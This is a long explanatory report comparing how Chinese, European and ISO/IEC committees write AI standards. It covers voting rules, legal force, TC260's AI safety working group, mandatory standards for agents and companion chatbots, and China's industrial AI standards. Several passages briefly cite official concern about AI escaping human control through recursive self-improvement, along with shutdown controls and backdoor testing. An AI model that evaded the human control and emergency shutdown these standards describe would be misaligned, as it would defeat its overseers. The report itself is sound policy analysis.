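# AI safety in Chinese, European and international standards bodies

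## Standards, standards bodies and how a standard becomes binding

A technical standard is a written set of requirements or instructions for making, testing or managing something the same way each time. A4 paper, shipping containers and wall sockets all follow standards. According to *Concepts, terms, definitions*, the glossary of Croatia's national standards institute (HZN), a standard differs from a company's internal rules in that the parties have reached consensus on the text and a recognised body has approved it. Chinese, European and international committees now write standards for artificial intelligence (AI), and laws, contracts and certificates rely on them.

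Technical experts write standards. Some come from companies, while others represent their countries or sit as individuals, and they negotiate everything from the definitions to the scope. Legislators delegate work to them because they know things that ministries don't, and because a standard is easier to revise than a law. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* (2026) gives both reasons. It also says that standards mainly serve industrial growth and trade between firms whose products connect, though they cover safety and quality too. The people now drafting rules for advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models, and the agents that developers build on them to carry out tasks) are therefore using a system that earlier committees built largely for commerce.

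### From proposal to publication

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are federations of national standards institutes, each with one member institute per country. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the first rulebook that the two organisations fully share, sets out the steps a standard goes through.

Work starts with a proposal, often from a national institute or another committee, and a vote that lasts 12 weeks by default. Participating members are countries that have signed up to take an active part rather than only observe, and two-thirds of those that vote must approve. At least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also promise to provide experts. This condition can keep out a subject that few countries know much about. A committee may ask for an exemption if the knowledge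 exists in only a handful of places, which is roughly the case with advanced AI.

A project leader and the experts then write a working draft and revise it until they agree. The text next goes to the whole committee as a committee draft for at least eight weeks of comments, and the committee must respond to every comment. Most of the argument over technical content belongs at this stage. All the national institutes then have 12 weeks to vote on an enquiry draft and six weeks to vote on a final draft, whose technical content can by then no longer be changed. Publication follows within six weeks. The chair may skip the committee draft stage, and an enquiry draft that passes without technical changes can go straight to publication.

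The three votes and the comment round take 38 weeks in total at their default lengths, excluding drafting time. A project has at most 36 months to reach the final vote, a period that spans several generations of AI models. This deadline can be extended once, by up to a year, after which the project lapses.

Throughout the drafting, the committee aims for consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. Consensus need not be unanimous, and the committee's leadership alone judges whether it exists. If the leadership thinks an objector doesn't represent an important interest, it records the objection and the work continues. Otherwise, it must try in good faith to resolve the objection. Under the rulebook, however, "a sustained opposition is not akin to a right to veto", so an objector who remains opposed can only appeal.

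In the formal votes at the enquiry and final stages, a draft needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. The quarter rule is often the stricter one. If 30 participating countries vote and nobody else does, 20 votes in favour satisfy the two-thirds rule, but eight negative votes exceed a quarter, so the draft needs 23 in favour. No single company can block a text this way, but eight countries can in this example, so anyone who wants a strict clause has to consider potential opponents from the start.

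Committees that need to publish quickly can choose a lighter type of document than a full standard. A Technical Specification suits a subject still in development and needs a two-thirds vote to pass. A Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent market need, passes by simple majority and lasts at most six years. Both may contain requirements. A Technical Report also passes by simple majority, but it may contain only information, not requirements or recommendations.

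European committees follow much the same sequence, with a public enquiry in which any interested party can comment. Chinese technical committees also draft texts and review them after a round of consultation, but a state authority then issues the national standard, whereas national institutes vote on European standards.

### Process, performance and interface requirements

The kind of requirement a standard contains matters as much as how people adopted the standard. A process requirement is a duty to have a procedure. For example, a café may have to keep a cleaning rota and name somebody responsible for it. The café can comply in full even if its kitchen is dirty, at least for a while. A performance requirement is a duty to reach a stated result in a stated test. A bicycle helmet, for example, must keep the shock to a dummy head below a set limit when a laboratory drops the helmet on an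 anvil. An interface requirement lets products from different makers work together, so that a plug fits any socket in the country.

HZN's *Types of standards* similarly has separate entries for process, product, interface and testing standards, the last of which cover methods of measurement. A performance requirement needs both a limit and a test that gives the same result in different laboratories.

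For AI, process requirements are by far the easiest to write. One example is Measure 8.1 of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that makers of general-purpose models can use to show that they meet the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the measure requires a provider to define and allocate four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A provider could do all of this without making any model safer, although the drafters presumably hope that giving people named duties will change how they behave.

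### Three routes to legal force

A standard becomes binding only when a state or the parties to a contract attach consequences to it. The Chinese, European and international systems do this in quite different ways.

China has the most direct route to making a standard binding. Under the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), companies must follow mandatory national standards, which carry the prefix GB, while the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones, marked GB/T. A further series, GB/Z, offers guidance. Ministries start and organise the drafting of mandatory standards, and the State Council, China's cabinet, approves them or authorises another body to do so. Mandatory standards may be set only to protect health, life and property, national security or the environment, or to meet the basic needs of economic and social management.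 Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that falls short of a mandatory standard in force. Offenders face civil liability and a mark on their credit record, and in serious cases prosecution.

GB/T standards are "recommended", but they become binding on a company that declares it follows them. A company is free to choose its standards, but it must announce which ones it follows. Its products and services must then meet those standards, and the company is liable under civil law if they don't.

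In the EU, standards gain legal effect indirectly. Since 1985 many EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the Commission issues a standardisation request, the standards bodies draft the standard, and the Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that whoever follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that it meets those duties. If it follows a cited standard, the Commission notes, the authorities must disprove conformity.

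A standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. EN 18286, the first standard supporting the AI Act, covers quality management at organisations that supply AI systems. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reported that it had been published, but a company that followed it fully that summer gained no presumption from doing so. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission had published its decision in the Official Journal. The Commission can later restrict or withdraw the reference if a member state or the European Parliament objects that the standard falls short of the law. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to speed up the standards system and give smaller companies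 a larger role in it, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

ISO and IEC publish international standards but have no state power to enforce them. A national institute may republish an international standard as a national one, a legislator may refer to it in a regulation, or a buyer may write it into a contract, which binds only the supplier. World Trade Organization rules give international standards a special status, which makes them a natural starting point for governments, but governments can still use other standards. The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and decided that it could not serve the AI Act's purposes, partly because it uses a different notion of risk.

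### What "safety" covers

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Article 1 of the law just described, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017), uses it for both the safety of life and property and national security. A Chinese standard on "AI *anquan*" may therefore concern accidents, hackers, leaked data or threats to the state, and only its scope clause settles which. Whether the English title uses "safety" or "security" depends on the translator.

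The English word "safety" is also ambiguous. In product law, it traditionally means that a product on the market doesn't injure its users, and the AI Act goes further by protecting fundamental rights alongside health and safety. Functional safety engineers use the word much more narrowly. They ask whether a protective function works when needed and how often it will fail, for instance whether a factory press stops when a hand breaks the light beam in front of it.

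People who work on advanced AI usually use "AI safety" in a different sense, to mean preventing large-scale harm from a model's capabilities, such as help with building a biological weapon or a system that its developer can no longer control. EU law reflects this difference. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A committee can therefore work on "AI safety" in good faith for years without addressing the dangers that worry the people who test the strongest models.

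### The bodies, and where safety sits in them

Four committees write most of the AI standards relevant to comparing China, Europe and the international system. Three other organisations also write AI standards.

| Body | What it is |
|---|---|
| TC260 | China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, which also writes AI safety standards |
| SAC/SC 42 | China's national AI subcommittee, the counterpart of the international one |
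| JTC 21 | The joint AI committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, founded in June 2021, which writes standards for the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | The international AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC |
| ITU | The United Nations agency for telecommunications, with a larger output of international AI standards than ISO and IEC |
| IEEE | An international association of engineers, at work on AI standards for longer than ISO and IEC |
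| ETSI | The European telecommunications standards body, which can also write harmonised standards |

A standards body's mandate, the formal statement of its purpose, is limited evidence of how seriously the body takes safety. Mandates are easy to write, and a broad one may list safety among a dozen subjects.

Under the ISO/IEC rules, a working group can draft standards, while an advisory group can only make recommendations to its parent committee, so it matters which of the two holds the safety work. The group's place in the committee tree also matters, because it determines how many layers of approval lie above the group.

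The share of current projects that deal with safety is a rough measure of how much of their time experts spend on it. One difficult test standard may take more work than five glossaries, and the share depends on how the person counting defines safety.

Another measure is the legal force of a body's output. A single GB standard can keep a product off the Chinese market, while even ten Technical Reports on the dangers of AI agents impose no obligations. The same body can easily rank high on one of the four measures and low on another.

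### Meaningful requirements

Making a standard legally binding achieves little if the standard contains no meaningful requirements. A requirement is meaningful if a developer could fail it, an outsider can check compliance, and meeting it lowers risk.

A requirement can lack any one of these properties and still have the others. A clause that calls for "appropriate" measures and lets the developer decide what is appropriate is hard to fail. A rule about how executives weigh risk in closed meetings might do good, but outsiders could not tell whether the executives had followed it. A maximum error rate on a fixed, public set of questions is easy to fail and easy to check, but a developer can meet it by training the model on those questions, which doesn't make the model safer.

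The checklist that the European Commission applies to draft harmonised standards comes close to the first two conditions. According to the Commission's summary, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests should be reproducible, so that compliance can be verified objectively. Requirements should also concern the product and its properties, not the company and its competence or resources. EN 18286 fits poorly with that last criterion, because a quality management system is a property of a company. But the AI Act requires such a system, so the committee could hardly have avoided the subject.

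Process requirements can be meaningful too. Compliance with Measure 8.1 of the Code of Practice is fairly easy to judge, because a provider that has named nobody as responsible has plainly failed, and anyone with access to its safety framework can see this. It is less clear that the measure reduces risk, since it does so only if the people named have the authority and the will to stop something.

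That doubt is hard to remove for any rule on advanced AI. A committee setting the limit for bicycle helmets can consult decades of data on head injuries, but there is no comparable record for a model that might help somebody make a pathogen. Those drafting a standard for such a model have to argue from experiments, near misses and judgement about how a test score relates to harm.

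## China's cybersecurity committee and its AI safety working group

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260, a cybersecurity committee, China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which also has committees for products such as farm machinery and wheelchairs, but in practice it works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI.

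The CAC has clear influence over the committee. TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a CAC deputy director, according to a meeting agenda from SESEC (2026), the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China, a project that the European Commission and the European standards bodies help fund. The CAC also proposes standards to the committee and guides its larger documents. In September 2025 the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding law on AI and instead maintained its influence through TC260, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The CAC has since issued binding rules on human-like AI services, and TC260 is writing an accompanying standard.

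The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs TC260's secretariat, which organises consultations and can publish some documents itself. CESI also runs the secretariat of SAC/SC 42, the national AI subcommittee (SESEC, 2026).

By April 2026 TC260 had published more than 400 national standards and was developing over 80 more, on subjects such as cryptography, identity checks and cloud computing. Seven numbered working groups, a special group for emerging technologies and a study group on international standards share the work. AI had no numbered working group of its own until that spring.

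### From practice guide to mandatory standard

TC260's lowest-ranking documents are technical reports and practice guides, neither of which is a national standard. A technical report surveys a field and suggests what to standardise. The secretariat describes its March 2026 report on AI in industrial robots as a reference for people who write national standards. A practice guide advises companies on current laws, standards and incidents, according to the preface of TC260's January 2026 draft guide to AI application security.

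These documents can appear quickly. On 31 March 2026, TC260 opened a two-week consultation on guidelines for deploying and using agents, and it issued them on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines for deployment* (2026). The comment period alone for a draft national standard is usually about two months.

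Voluntary national standards, labelled GB/T, rank next. China Briefing (2026) reports that regulators often use them to judge whether a company has complied with a binding law, and that state-owned enterprises may require them in tenders. Its publisher, the consultancy Dezan Shira, sells compliance advice and so has a reason to stress this. Mandatory GB standards rank highest, and a ministry or an equivalent office has to take responsibility for them.

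Work on home security cameras shows how a subject moves from a practice guide toward a national standard. In November 2025 the CAC proposed a cybersecurity label for connected products. In March 2026 TC260's secretariat issued a draft practice guide that would serve as the basis for testing cameras, and within weeks a working group had a proposal for a national standard based on the guide. For AI agents, work on different types of documents is overlapping. The secretariat released a technical report on agents on 31 March, and the deployment guidelines followed on 1 July. By then the state had approved a project to write a mandatory standard.

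Some practice guides are closer to statements of values. TC260-005, the ethics-safety guidelines for AI applications that the committee published on 19 May 2026, has nine principles, including fairness, privacy and "Life Above All Else", as translated in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). Its minimum requirements for companies are to maintain human control, prevent misuse of data and pay attention to vulnerable groups. Service providers should also set up procedures for emergency intervention and let people opt out. An inspector could check whether an opt-out exists, but it's much harder to imagine a breach of "Life Above All Else" that wouldn't already have come to a court's attention.

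### The working group on AI safety

On 20 March 2026 TC260 invited organisations to join a new Working Group 9 (WG9), which is to survey AI safety standards and their trends, propose a system of standards, and write them. Companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies could apply if they had legal status in China and worked in the field, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). English sources usually translate the *anquan* in WG9's name as "security".

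TC260 formally established the group, WG9, at its standards week in Zhuhai, from 31 March to 3 April. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. WG9 already had 89 member organisations, some of them Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. At its first meeting it discussed eight new proposals, five standards in development and two translations, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). The agenda names only six of the eight proposals, and one of those, on code generation, is also among the standards in development. It therefore names ten separate projects, excluding the translations.

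| WG9 project | Stage in Zhuhai | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like AI services (mandatory) | Proposal | Content control, data protection and users' dependence on AI |
| Agent applications (mandatory) | Draft | Cybersecurity, with some provisions for human control |
| Basic specification for agents | Proposal | Cybersecurity |
| Large models in government | Proposal | Cybersecurity |
| Code generation services | Proposal and draft | Cybersecurity |
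| Secure training corpora | Proposal | Content control |
| Detection of AI-generated content | Proposal | Content control |
| AI and minors | Draft for comment | Content control and child protection |
| Maturity of AI security capabilities | Draft for comment | Cybersecurity |
| Classification and grading of AI applications | Draft for comment | Several kinds of risk |

Titles give limited information for sorting projects, and a few could go elsewhere. A "secure" corpus, for example, might be one without banned content, one without poisoned data, or both. Still, cybersecurity is about as prominent in the list as content control, unlike in TC260's earlier work on generative AI. The draft of its standard for generative AI services dealt mainly with stopping models from producing material that the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography to criticism of its monopoly on power, according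 to the introduction to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Another working group, WG8, handles most data protection work. In Zhuhai it took up two proposals on AI. One covers the data that agents process and would require a check each time an agent retrieves data, calls a tool or writes to its long-term memory. The other covers the personal information of people who use AI and would let them keep their data out of training in four clicks or fewer.

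WG9 met again in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended and discussed 16 proposed national standards. That is a lot to cover in two days, and the number of proposals reflects the group's ambition more than its progress.

Two of the Zhuhai drafts were published over the summer. On 15 July TC260 released the draft on classifying and grading AI applications. Developers and operators would classify an application by its setting, its task, and how capable and autonomous it is. They would then grade it on five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major", by the likelihood and severity of harm, and the highest applicable level would count for the whole application. China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027, but 2026 seems likelier because comment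 periods usually last two months. No grade counts as a failure, so the draft matters chiefly for the duties that regulators may later attach to each level.

The other draft covers how to assess the maturity of an organisation's AI security capabilities. It was open for comment from 26 August to 25 October, according to *TC260's Seven National Standards for Public Comments* (2026), a notice from USITO, a trade association for American technology companies in China. Maturity assessments normally rate an organisation's procedures and provide little information about how its models behave.

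TC260 also returned to agents in lower-level documents. On 29 July it released two draft practice guides, one on AI browsers and one on how agents interact, and allowed two weeks for comments, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines Addressing AI Browser Security* (2026). The second covers identity checks, access control and secure communication among agents and between agents and their tools, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026). These are traditional cybersecurity subjects, and they matter for agents regardless of one's view of more distant dangers.

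### Two mandatory standards

Both mandatory projects on WG9's list began with the regulator. The first concerns human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots that imitate a personality and respond to a user's emotions. On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for these services and took comments until 26 January. According to SESEC's summary, the CAC wanted to prevent AI from alienating human emotions or distorting human cognition. WG9 was to develop the standard in parallel so that it would match the rules.

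The proposal that WG9 discussed in Zhuhai has a basic and an enhanced level and covers data security, content safety and risk management. Members debated how to prevent people from relying too much on such services, how to protect children, whether the levels were fine-grained enough, and how users could delete what a chatbot remembers. The CAC issued the final rules that same April, so the drafters have to revise their text substantially to fit them, and the leaders of WG9 expect approval for publication in April 2027, according to SESEC. Because the committee is following the regulator's timetable, members can debate how a service should meet its duties but have little room to debate whether to have a binding standard.

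The CAC also proposed the second standard, on the basic security of agent applications. The state-owned operator China Mobile leads the drafting, and the other drafters are CESI and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre. WG9 already had a draft in Zhuhai, almost three months before 国家标准委 (2026), the Standardization Administration of China, formally approved the project in a notice on 27 June. The notice contains plans for 29 mandatory standards, most of them for products such as woodworking machines, hedge trimmers and electric wheelchairs, and lists the agent standard first. The Communist Party's central cyberspace office, which is the same institution as the CAC under another name, is responsible for the standard and has entrusted the work to TC260.

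The drafters have 18 months, the longest period for any project in the notice, so the standard is due around December 2027. It is also the only one of the 29 projects with a planned English version, presumably because foreign companies will need to read it.

SESEC reported three objections to making the agent standard mandatory: the definition of an "intelligent agent" is unclear, the technology is immature, and binding rules might come too early and hold back innovation. The first seems the most serious, because a company cannot comply until it knows whether its product is an agent. The proposed scope covers any agent application, on a device or in the cloud, that can use system or local tools to do what a user wants. Read literally, this might include a phone assistant that sets an alarm.

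The immaturity of AI agents is a better argument against detailed tests than against having a standard at all. A test built around this year's agents would soon be out of date. But the draft mainly covers subjects that will still matter for almost any agent in 2028: which permissions an agent has, which tools it may call, when a human must step in, what it logs and how to shut it down in an emergency. Clauses this general may be hard to fail, in which case the standard would bind everyone but require little.

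Both sides can cite government policy on agents. On 8 May the CAC and two economic ministries issued joint guidelines on agents as vulnerabilities linked to new open-source technology were growing, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Accelerates AI Agent Governance amid Emerging Security Risks* (2026). The policy aims for 70 percent adoption of agents across major industries by 2027. It foresees mandatory standards for high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety, and self-regulation for low-risk ones, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. A mandatory standard for agent applications in general fits poorly with that division, unless its drafters set only minimal common requirements and leave stricter ones to each sector.

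The June approval settled the immediate question in favour of a binding standard. A text due at the end of 2027 probably doesn't count as early, since companies are already using agents across the economy. The harder arguments will probably be about the definition. The standard also has some competition. A technical committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has started its own project on general security requirements for agents, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*.

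### The risk list behind the standards

Since 2024, TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September, during China's national cybersecurity week. The framework, which isn't binding, lists the risks of AI, proposes technical and administrative responses, and gives drafters topics for standards.

Version 1.0 sorted risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data or a model that nobody can explain. Application risks come from how it is used, such as deepfake fraud or a failure in critical infrastructure. Version 2.0 added a third class, derivative risks, for wider effects on society such as lost jobs.

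Version 2.0, from 15 September 2025, covers nearly thirty risks and pairs specific ones with technical countermeasures. TC260 proposes that developers keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons fields out of training data, so that terrorists can't learn from a model how to build such weapons. To guard against loss of control, it proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and says in an appendix that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. The countermeasures vary in quality. For defects that spread from an open-source model into everything built on it, TC260 proposes only strengthening the assessment of such defects, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

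The main new subject in version 2.0 was open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call its discussion of them the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from models whose weights anyone can download. TC260 also wrote much more about work, including a decline in demand for traditional labour, and about emotional dependence on AI. Version 1.0 had mentioned weapons and loss of control, but 2.0 covered both at greater length and included countermeasures. Another important addition was a scheme for grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

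Sheehan and Singer think the framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience, even though TC260 publishes it in Chinese and English and presented the first version as a contribution to China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The CAC chose to release version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event, a week before the United Nations General Assembly. Four months after releasing the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the domestic standards needed to implement it, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in force.

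Later events support their reading. Ten days after releasing 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on grading AI risks, and in July 2026 a draft on that subject went out for public comment. An idea in the framework became a draft standard in ten months, which is quick for a standard.

None of the ten WG9 projects from Zhuhai focuses mainly on the framework's most alarming risks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The agent standard comes closest, with its provisions for human intervention and emergency shutdown, and grading could single out very dangerous systems if the final criteria allow it. Political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, and Sheehan and Singer doubt that this will change. They see the attention to catastrophic risks as an attempt to think ahead, a fair description given that these risks have a countermeasure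 but no dedicated standard.

Version 3.0 replaced 2.0 on 14 September 2026. TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance, and the CAC's own data and technology centre took part, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), an announcement on the state news agency Xinhua's website (新华网). The new version treats the risks of agents and of robots and other embodied AI separately, and adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents. In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 says that AI has begun to accelerate its own development through recursive self-improvement. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of that development could escape human prediction and control, a concern few standards committees have put in writing.

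Companies have some reason to take the framework seriously, even though the law doesn't require them to. In a state television interview, Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

### TC260 on the four measures

TC260's mandate is broad enough to cover almost any AI danger. WG9's three tasks leave the meaning of *anquan* open, so the group could write a standard on biological weapons or loss of control without changing its remit. It could also fulfil that remit by working only on code generation and fake images for the next five years.

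The safety work has a strong position in the committee. WG9 can draft standards itself, and it sits directly under a committee whose chairman comes from the regulator, the CAC. That link should help a draft standard get approved once the CAC wants it, but it also makes WG9 unlikely to press for a strict rule that the CAC doesn't want.

In April 2026, WG9 was developing five of the more than 80 standards in progress at TC260, or roughly one in sixteen. Its proposals suggest that this share will rise. Only the agent and grading projects come close to covering safety in the sense of the dangers of advanced AI, and both have other main purposes.

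TC260 ranks highest on legal force. Once the two mandatory standards take effect, it will be illegal for a company to offer a human-like chatbot or an agent in China that doesn't meet them. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) points out that the agent standard would extend Chinese AI rules beyond content moderation and training data to systems that act autonomously.

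In practice, that force will depend on whether anyone can test for compliance. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another of version 3.0's drafters, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. 央广网, the website of China's national radio, quoted both in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Until such tests exist, inspectors will find it easier to check whether an agent keeps logs than whether its guardrails work.

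## China's industrial AI standards

TC260 writes only a small part of China's AI standards. Far more projects belong to a second track under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which exists to help Chinese industry grow. Its committees work on chips, models, agents and robots, and on the use of AI in steelworks and ports. They also do some work on risk.

### The 2024 guidelines and their targets

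MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) is the main guiding document for this track. MIIT issued it jointly with the state planning commission, the Standardization Administration and the CAC, the regulator behind TC260. Its stated goal is "seizing the development opportunities in the AI industry", though it also calls for balancing development with security.

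The guidelines' targets for 2026 are that China should write more than 50 new national and sector standards (a ministry issues sector standards for its own industry), get more than 1,000 companies to promote and apply standards, and help develop at least 20 international standards.

China has very probably met the first target. MIIT vice-minister Xin Guobin said in August 2026 that China had nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026), but he didn't say when the count began. A narrower count also exceeds 50. China published more than 40 national AI standards between the start of 2025 and June 2026, according to Cailian Press's *2025年至今我国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准* (2026), and MIIT's AI committee had issued 23 sector standards by April 2026. Some of the 40 may be guidance documents, which Chinese media also call national standards, so a strict count might only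 just exceed 50.

The international target in the guidelines was easy because it called only for participation. In November 2026, an official of the State Administration for Market Regulation said that China was leading work on 78 AI standards in ISO and IEC, 29 of them foundational and 49 for particular industries (Wang, 2026, *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*).

Neither number says anything about safety. Fifty file formats would have met the domestic target just as well.

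Safety and governance is the last of the guidelines' seven parts, after basic standards, basic support (data, chips and software), key technologies, products and services, manufacturing, and industry applications. It has two subheadings, compared with twelve for key technologies. Its place in the list is weak evidence of low priority, and the guidelines call for safety standards throughout the life cycle of AI products. The safety subjects they name are mostly data, algorithm and model security, testing, content labels, fairness and ethical review. The guidelines don't mention weapons or loss of control, although TC260's first risk framework mentioned both about three months later.

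### Who does what

SAC/SC 42, the national AI subcommittee, dates from March 2020. It belongs to TC28, the national committee for information technology, which MIIT administers, according to SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026*. A separate group, the National Artificial Intelligence Standardization General Group, plans the national system of AI standards and coordinates what each standard covers and who is responsible for it.

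In December 2024 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) set up its own committee, MIIT/TC1, to write sector standards for AI. Its 41 members included managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to TechNode's *China’s Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, runs the secretariat. MIIT's founding proposal lists five fields of work, with safety governance last.

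By April 2026 the new committee had grown to more than 1,000 member organisations and eight working groups, and 261 standards were in early research or proposed as projects, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization*. Safety governance was one focus, alongside robots, model evaluation and deciding which companies count as part of the AI industry.

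In principle, SAC/SC 42 writes national standards and MIIT/TC1 writes sector standards. According to the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA, 2024), ministries should not write a sector standard where a recommended national one exists, or for technical requirements that cut across sectors. This rule is hard to apply to AI because the same model may be used in a bank and a coal mine. For instance, MIIT/TC1 has a project on general security requirements for agents, a subject that seems clearly cross-sector.

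The committees overlap in practice. CESI's slide deck *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) assigns multimodal models, robots and agents to both TC28 and MIIT/TC1. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* raises the possibility that SAC/SC 42 and MIIT/TC1 will compete. CESI runs SAC/SC 42's secretariat and is a vice-chair of MIIT/TC1, which should prevent some of the duplication.

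### What the 344 standards are for

In July 2025 SAC/SC 42 and the coordinating group had a list of 280 standards for the national system. By December it had grown to 344, of which 136 were national and 208 sectoral, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). National projects account for 53 of the 64 additions. The list is a plan, so it includes many unfinished standards.

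SAC/SC 42 had seven named priorities at the end of 2025.

| Priority | Main purpose | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Agent interconnection | Let agents from different makers identify, find and work with one another | Interface, with some security |
| Grading of smart devices | Rank phones, televisions, glasses and other products by intelligence | Industrial |
| Enterprise maturity | Rate how well a company has adopted AI | Industrial |
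| Computing benchmarks | Compare the performance of AI hardware | Industrial |
| Evaluation of large models | Compare models' abilities and services | Industrial, with some safety |
| Guide to choosing large models | Help companies pick and deploy a model | Industrial |
| Robots and other embodied AI | Grade systems and set requirements for models and data | Industrial, with some safety |

None of the seven is mainly about safety. The scheme for grading smart devices responds to a commercial complaint that buyers can't tell how intelligent a product is. Its nine parts range from a reference framework to one on earphones. Manufacturers will want a high grade, whereas TC260's draft for grading AI applications treats capability and autonomy as reasons to examine risk more closely. A new feature could therefore raise both a product's grade under the first scheme and its risk level under the second.

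Huawei and Alibaba Cloud are among the leaders of the enterprise maturity project. CESI's slides from July 2025 describe a maturity model with six areas, including security and trustworthiness. SESEC's December account of the national project lists five: strategy, resources, application, management and efficiency. Security is no longer a separate area, though it may be covered under management.

The computing benchmarks are more demanding. One published standard gives methods for testing the performance of AI servers, and a manufacturer can do badly on them. Chinese committees can evidently write reproducible tests when the industry wants to compare products. Tests of a model's safety are harder to write because people disagree about what to measure.

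CESI also has a benchmark for large models, LMBench. It has used it to test models from ten organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, and produce a list of approved models for state-owned enterprises. The evaluation is voluntary, but a company that misses the list may lose large customers. The benchmark's security part covers legal compliance, "value alignment" and privacy. CESI lists 25 standards and projects connected with LMBench, including three about steel and one whose title mentions the alignment of language models.

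Much of the remaining work is on interfaces and has an industrial purpose. TC28 is writing standards to make Chinese chips and software work together, which CESI presents as a response to the dominance of Nvidia's chips and two American software frameworks. Whether these standards affect safety depends on what people later build on the hardware.

### The Trustworthy AI group

CESI's slides show fourteen technical groups, on subjects such as trustworthy AI, chips, computer vision and open-source software, and another fourteen for individual industries and regions. The subcommittee planned to add groups in 2026 for industries such as petrochemicals, cars and building materials.

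The Trustworthy AI group's main standard so far is GB/T 46347, published in October 2025, on assessing how well an organisation manages AI risk. At the December meeting, the group mostly discussed a proposed national standard on the risks of generative AI. Its drafters were mainly from Alibaba Cloud and were also contributing to an international document on the subject. Most of the Chinese experts were enthusiastic, and many wanted to publish before the international version was ready. They hoped to give China an early framework and a first-mover advantage, so industrial policy was part of the case even for a safety standard.

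The group's political backing comes from the AI+ plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy. Action 14 of the plan makes trustworthy AI a key task for improving safety and security, and SAC/SC 42 presents the group's work as a response to it. But officials also cite the plan as authority for agent interconnection and device grading.

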